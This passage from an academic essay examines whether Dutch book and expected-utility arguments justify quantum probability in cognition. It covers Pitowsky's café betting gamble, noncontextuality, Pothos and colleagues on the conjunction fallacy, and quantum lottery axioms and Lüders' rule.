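In *Betting on the Outcomes of Measurements*, Pitowsky (2003) tried to make this connection with a four-stage gamble. In the café, a customer comes in and the bookie announces several questions, such as the drink question and the place question. The waiter bets on the answers to all of them. The bookie then chooses one question and returns the money staked on the others. Finally, the bookie asks the customer the chosen question and pays out. The waiter doesn't need to know quantum theory, just the possible answers and which of them the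 questions share.

Pitowsky gives two rules for rational betting. Under Rule 1, the waiter's prices for the answers to each question are ordinary probabilities. This follows from the Dutch book argument, because the waiter ends up with bets on only one question and does not know in advance which one. Under Rule 2, an answer that belongs to two questions has the same price in both. This condition is called noncontextuality.

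The two rules limit prices even when the gamble has only a few questions. One of Pitowsky's examples has seven questions with three answers each, built from 13 rays in three-dimensional space. If the waiter is certain of the ray (1, 0, 2)/√5, adding up the prices question by question shows he can't pay more than 50 cents for the ray (1, 1, 0)/√2. The trace formula gives that ray a probability of 1/10, so the rules leave the waiter a good deal of freedom. Pitowsky's later paper *Quantum mechanics as a theory of probability* confirms that prices in finite gambles need not come from a quantum state.

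To get the trace formula, Pitowsky lets the bookie announce every basis of a space with three or more dimensions. Nobody can stake money on infinitely many questions, so the waiter only promises to pay, and the bookie cancels all the promises except those for the chosen question. Rules 1 and 2 then make the waiter's prices a frame function, and Gleason's theorem supplies the density operator.

### Two prices for "nothing"

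Rule 2 does not follow from the Dutch book argument, as Pitowsky acknowledges. Suppose a waiter who follows the Equal rule pays 33 cents for a ticket on "nothing" when the question is "Coffee, tea or nothing?" and 50 cents when it is "A drink or nothing?" The bookie sells him the 50-cent ticket and buys the 33-cent one from him. If both tickets counted, their payouts would cancel out and the waiter would be certain to lose 17 cents. But the bookie asks only one question and cancels the bet on the other, so the waiter can gain whichever question is asked. He keeps the bookie's 33 cents if the customer hears "Coffee, tea or nothing?" and orders coffee, and he makes 50 cents if the customer hears "A drink or nothing?" and says "nothing".

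The waiter would face a certain loss if one fact settled both tickets, for example if customers wrote on a card whether they wanted nothing before they heard any question. But Gleason's theorem requires a single price for each ray in the space. If a card settled every ray in advance, each customer would have a definite answer to every question, which the Kochen–Specker theorem rules out in three or more dimensions. The Dutch book argument can therefore justify noncontextuality for some answers, but not for all those that Gleason's theorem requires.

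Pitowsky also defends Rule 2 by asking why the waiter gives "nothing" two prices if he thinks it is the same event in both questions. The waiter could reply that his prices are conditional probabilities, which depend on the question the bookie chooses. Pitowsky objects that the waiter must then fit all the questions into a single list of possibilities, which distorts how the answers are related. His proof uses eleven questions with four answers each. Every answer occurs in two or four of the questions, so no possibility can make exactly one answer to each question true, for the same reason as with the 18 rays described earlier. The waiter therefore has to add possibilities that are never observed when someone asks one of the questions.

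Pitowsky compares him to a person who believes that a coin has three sides, "head", "belly" and "tail", each with probability 1/3, and that tossing the coin always prevents "belly" from showing. This person bets on tosses like everybody else, and no bookie can make a Dutch book against them, but their theory of coins is not altogether rational.

The comparison is unfair to the waiter, because he can list every pairing of a question with a possible answer, such as "the bookie asked the drink question and the customer said coffee". The extra possibilities, which correspond to "belly", are then the cases in which the bookie asked something else. A waiter who thinks the wording of a question influences customers has good reason to keep such a list.

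Pitowsky also concedes that it is hard to say when two procedures have an outcome in common. Physicists treat outcomes as the same if they are equally probable in every state, so it would be circular to justify the equal probabilities by saying that the outcomes are the same. He therefore takes the identity of the outcomes as given, as if the same dial displayed the result in both procedures. In the café, the waiter could write the same word on his slip after either question, but customers might still give that answer more often to one question than to the other.

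Physicists know from long experience with particles that the probability of an outcome does not depend on what else they measure, so they have good reason to accept Rule 2. For people, the evidence often suggests that the probability does depend on this. In the "Meals" experiment described earlier, 34% chose cake when the other course was the main course, and 65% did when it was the starter. Suppose a bettor on these choices follows Rule 2 and so insists on the same price, 50 cents, in both cases. An opponent who knows the results can sell the bettor tickets in the first case and buy them in the second, and the bettor will lose about 15 cents per ticket on average.

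*Born's rule as a quantum extension of Bayesian coherence* (2020) concludes that someone who believes a system is quantum must use the Born rule or be open to a Dutch book. It states this belief openly as an extra premise, expressed as assumptions about the probabilities of hypothetical experiments. A psychologist can accept the result and still ask whether anyone should make those assumptions about a café customer.

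### Can the conjunction effect be rational?

Pothos and colleagues instead use the Dutch book argument to argue that a person who judges by quantum probability is not irrational, even when the judgments look like fallacies. They show that quantum probabilities satisfy each of the conditions that betting prices must satisfy. One condition concerns conditional bets, such as a ticket on "here" that the bookie cancels unless the customer has first said "coffee". Under Lüders' rule, the price of this ticket times the price of "coffee" equals the price of "coffee, then here", as the condition requires.

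The proof deals with one order of questions at a time. For a fixed order, the quantum model gives an ordinary distribution over pairs of answers, and so does any other rule whose probabilities add up to 1 at each step. The Dutch book argument shows that bettors must follow the rules of ordinary probability to avoid a certain loss, and that following them is enough. For quantum probability, it shows only that following the rules is enough, since countless other rules also avoid a certain loss.

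The conjunction fallacy is the difficult case. In the plane used earlier, "bank teller" has probability 0.03 and "feminist, then bank teller" has probability 0.31. Suppose someone uses these probabilities as prices for tickets that pay $1 if the description is true. A bookie sells them a ticket on "feminist and bank teller" for 31 cents and buys from them a ticket on "bank teller" for 3 cents, which leaves them 28 cents down. They can never win the money back, because whenever their ticket pays $1, they owe the bookie $1 for the other.

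Pothos and colleagues reply that "bank teller" may mean something different next to "feminist". If so, the ticket on both can pay when "bank teller" on its own is false, in which case the person makes 72 cents. The loss is no longer certain, so the effect is not a fallacy given how the person understands the questions.

This reply is correct, but it could be used to excuse almost any prices, because a bettor may price two different events however they like. Pothos and colleagues prefer the quantum model to an ordinary model with two meanings because the quantum model's geometry relates those meanings, but the Dutch book argument does not support that geometry.

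They accept that the excuse does not work for Linda, because someone could check a public record to see whether she is a bank teller, and that would settle both tickets. They say the same of people who think a Scandinavian is more likely to have blond hair and blue eyes than to have blond hair. For Bill, the accountant who might play jazz, they allow an exception if someone can say exactly how the meaning of "plays jazz" changes, for instance from playing with passion to playing out of obligation.

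Pothos and colleagues describe two kinds of situation in which the effect can be rational, apart from questions whose meaning changes. In one, checking on something disturbs it, as with the baby who moves when her parents look in. In the other, the person who settles the bet understands the questions in the same shifting way as the bettor. Pothos and colleagues guess that this last kind is the most common.

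Their example of a trader is harder to defend. They suggest that the trader may rationally think it more likely that a Samsung phone explodes and Apple's shares rise than that Apple's shares rise, because the explosion turns Apple into a different competitor. But the stock exchange publishes one price for Apple's shares, so a trader who bets this way is certain to lose money. Under ordinary probability, an explosion can already make a rise more likely, but the explosion and the rise together cannot be more likely than the rise.

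### Quantum lotteries

Economists often start from preferences instead of prices. They list conditions that a rational person's choices should meet and prove that anyone who meets them acts as if maximising expected utility. Aerts and Sozzo left this task open for their quantum theory of bets. Danilov, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Vergopoulos took it up in *Dynamic consistency of expected utility under non-classical (quantum) uncertainty* (2018).

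They study quantum lotteries, each of which consists of a question, which may be unsharp, and a prize for each answer. If several answers carry the same prize, adding their effects gives a shorter version of the lottery, which they call its canonical form. For example, a lottery that pays $10 for coffee, $10 for tea and $0 for "nothing" has a canonical form that pays $10 for "some drink" and $0 for "nothing". The axioms concern a person's ranking of all quantum lotteries.

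| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| A0, no framing | A lottery ranks the same as its canonical form |
| A1, weak order | The person can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons are transitive |
| A2, independence | If T is at least as good as S, then a coin toss between T and any third lottery is at least as good as the same toss between S and that lottery |
| A3, continuity | If a lottery ranks strictly between S and T, then some random mixture of S and T is worse than it and another is better |
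| A4, monotonicity | Replacing the prize for an answer with a better one never makes a lottery worse |

Danilov and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when it comes from a utility function u and a "belief functional" β. The functional gives every symmetric matrix a number. It is linear, never negative for an effect, and equal to 1 for the identity matrix. The value of a lottery with effects E₁ to Eₙ and prizes x₁ to xₙ is

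u(x₁)β(E₁) + … + u(xₙ)β(Eₙ).

Every such functional has the form β(E) = tr(ρE) for a single density operator ρ. Unless the person is indifferent between all lotteries, the ranking determines ρ uniquely and u up to a choice of zero point and unit.

The proof starts by treating each question separately. Within a single question, a quantum lottery is an ordinary bet, and a 1963 theorem by the statistician Frank Anscombe and the economist Robert Aumann supplies a utility function and assigns a probability to each answer. At this stage, the same answer could have different probabilities in different questions.

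A0 removes this possibility. Take a lottery that pays a good prize for the answer E and a bad prize for every other answer. Its canonical form has only two effects, E and I − E, whatever the original question. The lottery must therefore have the same value in every question that includes E, so E has a single probability. If the lottery pays the good prize for both E and F, its canonical form pays it for E + F, so the probability of E + F is the sum of the probabilities of E and F. A0 thus provides both noncontextuality and additivity across questions. Danilov and colleagues note its similarity to Pitowsky's Rule 2.

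They also note that other economists reject such an axiom to allow for framing effects, in which the description of a choice influences people. This is awkward for quantum cognition, since its supporters often say it explains framing effects. The work on unpacking described earlier suggests that people would pay more for a lottery that names coffee and tea separately than for one on "some drink", but A0 requires both to have the same value.

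### Is Gleason's theorem still necessary?

Danilov and colleagues do not need Gleason's theorem. Their lotteries include unsharp questions, so β is additive over effects, and it extends to a linear function on matrices much as in Busch's proof. Their result therefore also holds in two dimensions.

Danilov and colleagues need the same assumption as Busch's theorem. They identify an answer with its matrix, so two lotteries with equal matrices and prizes are the same lottery, however the waiter carries them out. In the earlier example, two waiters use different procedures to tick a box, but both ticks have the same effect. A bettor who wins $100 for a tick and believes that the customer follows Hall's cubic rule would value the bet at $75 with one waiter and $63 with the other, which violates the theory. No bookie can exploit the difference, because the customer deals with only one of the waiters.

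Gleason's theorem is still needed if people bet only on sharp answers. *Non-Classical Expected Utility Theory*, an earlier paper by two of the same economists, illustrates this. In it, Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky replace the matrices with a general lattice of propositions, like the one for the firefly. They assume that every bet is worth some guaranteed amount, and that for bets on the same question, this amount is additive and never falls when the payoffs rise.

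Under their "agreement axiom", if the answer to one question always reveals the answer to another, a bet on the less detailed question is worth the same when the bookie asks the more detailed one. For example, "Coffee, tea or nothing?" and the place question both reveal the answer to "A drink or nothing?", so a bet on "nothing" has the same value in all three. Together, the axioms give each proposition a unique probability. These probabilities need not follow the trace formula, since the firefly that always stays in one quadrant satisfies every axiom. But if the propositions are all the subspaces of a real or complex space with at least three dimensions, Gleason's theorem gives the trace formula.

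### People who can't compare every bet

A1 is also a strong assumption, because it requires a person to be able to compare every pair of bets. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (Duarte, 2026) quotes Aumann's remark that of all the axioms of utility theory, this one is "perhaps the most questionable". Duarte drops it, and also gives up certain loss as the test of rationality. An act in this theory is a plan that triggers a particular effect in each possible state of the world, such as rain or sunshine. One act is at least as good as another if its value is at least as high under every pair (p, ρ) in a family, where p gives the probabilities of the states of the world and ρ is a density operator. If some pairs give one act the higher value and others give the other act the higher value, the person does not rank the two acts.

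Reaching this form requires two further conditions: a larger effect must never be worth less than a smaller one, and each utility function in the family must compare effects in the same way in every state of the world. Duarte does not claim that these conditions are the weakest possible, and acknowledges that they have no parallel in Anscombe and Aumann's theory.

*A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* also replaces the single density operator with a set of them. Its postulates fix the value of a bet with matrix A at ψᵀAψ when the person knows the state is ψ. A person who doesn't know the state may have a lowest and a highest acceptable price instead of one fair price. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace had made the stronger claim that, if quantum mechanics describes many worlds, any rational person must bet at the rates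 given by the Born rule.

In Ellsberg's urn, for example, suppose a person's set of states covers every possible mixture of yellow and black balls. "Red" is then better than "black" in some states and worse in others, so such a theory permits either choice. It also permits both of Ellsberg's preferences at once, without a change of state, but it no longer predicts what people will choose. Each state in the set still follows the trace formula, because both papers represent bets by matrices from the start.

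### Changing one's mind consistently

Danilov and colleagues also derive Lüders' rule from preferences. Suppose that after a person with state ρ learns that answer A has occurred, their new ranking of lotteries is still complete and transitive. Two axioms connect the new ranking with the old one.

Axiom A6, compatible dynamic consistency, applies to lotteries that agree outside A and whose effects commute with A. The person must rank such lotteries in the same order before and after learning A. For instance, someone who would rather bet on coffee than on tea should still prefer the bet on coffee after learning that the customer wants some drink. The axiom plays the same role as the ratio condition in the previous section. Pitowsky also derives Lüders' rule, by requiring only that A be certain in the next gamble. That requirement is enough if A is a single ray, but a larger A also needs a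 condition like A6.

Under A5, or consequentialism, only the part of a lottery inside A counts. This extends the classical idea that possibilities we have ruled out should no longer affect our choices. A5 and A6 both hold exactly when the new ranking comes from the state AρA/tr(ρA).

A5 is a stronger assumption than it sounds, because it already contains the squared-cosine rule for anyone who is certain of a ray. Suppose a person has just learned "hot" in the plane where "hot" and "sweet" are 30° apart. Restricting the projector for "sweet" to the "hot" ray gives 0.75, so under A5 a ticket on "sweet" must be worth the same as a raffle ticket that wins 75% of the time. A person who believes in Hall's cubic rule would give "sweet" a probability of only 56%.

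Danilov and colleagues point out that their theory lacks another kind of consistency, which they call recursive. In the classical theory, if you will value a bet at some amount whatever you learn next, you should value it at that amount now. In their example, a customer thinks a new smartphone is excellent with probability 0.25 and otherwise standard. An excellent phone is worth $600 to her and a standard one $100, so the expected value is $225 and she refuses to pay $300. The seller then talks about famous people, and she asks whether Beyoncé uses this phone. In the model, this question is at 45° to the question of quality. After either answer, the phone is excellent with probability 0.5 and its expected value is $350 (Danilov and colleagues mistakenly write $400), so she buys it.

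They regard this as a strength of the theory, because it describes how sellers manipulate buyers. They argue that recursive consistency loses much of its appeal when asking a question can change how things turn out. That is a good defence if the bet concerns the customer's own next answer, which the conversation may change, but not if it concerns the quality of a phone, which does not depend on whether anyone has talked about Beyoncé.

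The same model exposes the customer to a Dutch book spread over time. Suppose she already owns the phone and values it at $225. The seller buys it from her for $230, mentions Beyoncé, and sells it back to her for $340. She ends up with the same phone and $110 less, whatever the seller told her about Beyoncé. If she had expected the conversation, she would have valued the phone at $350 from the start under the model, and she would have refused to sell. But then she would have changed her mind about the phone's quality because she expected someone to mention Beyoncé.
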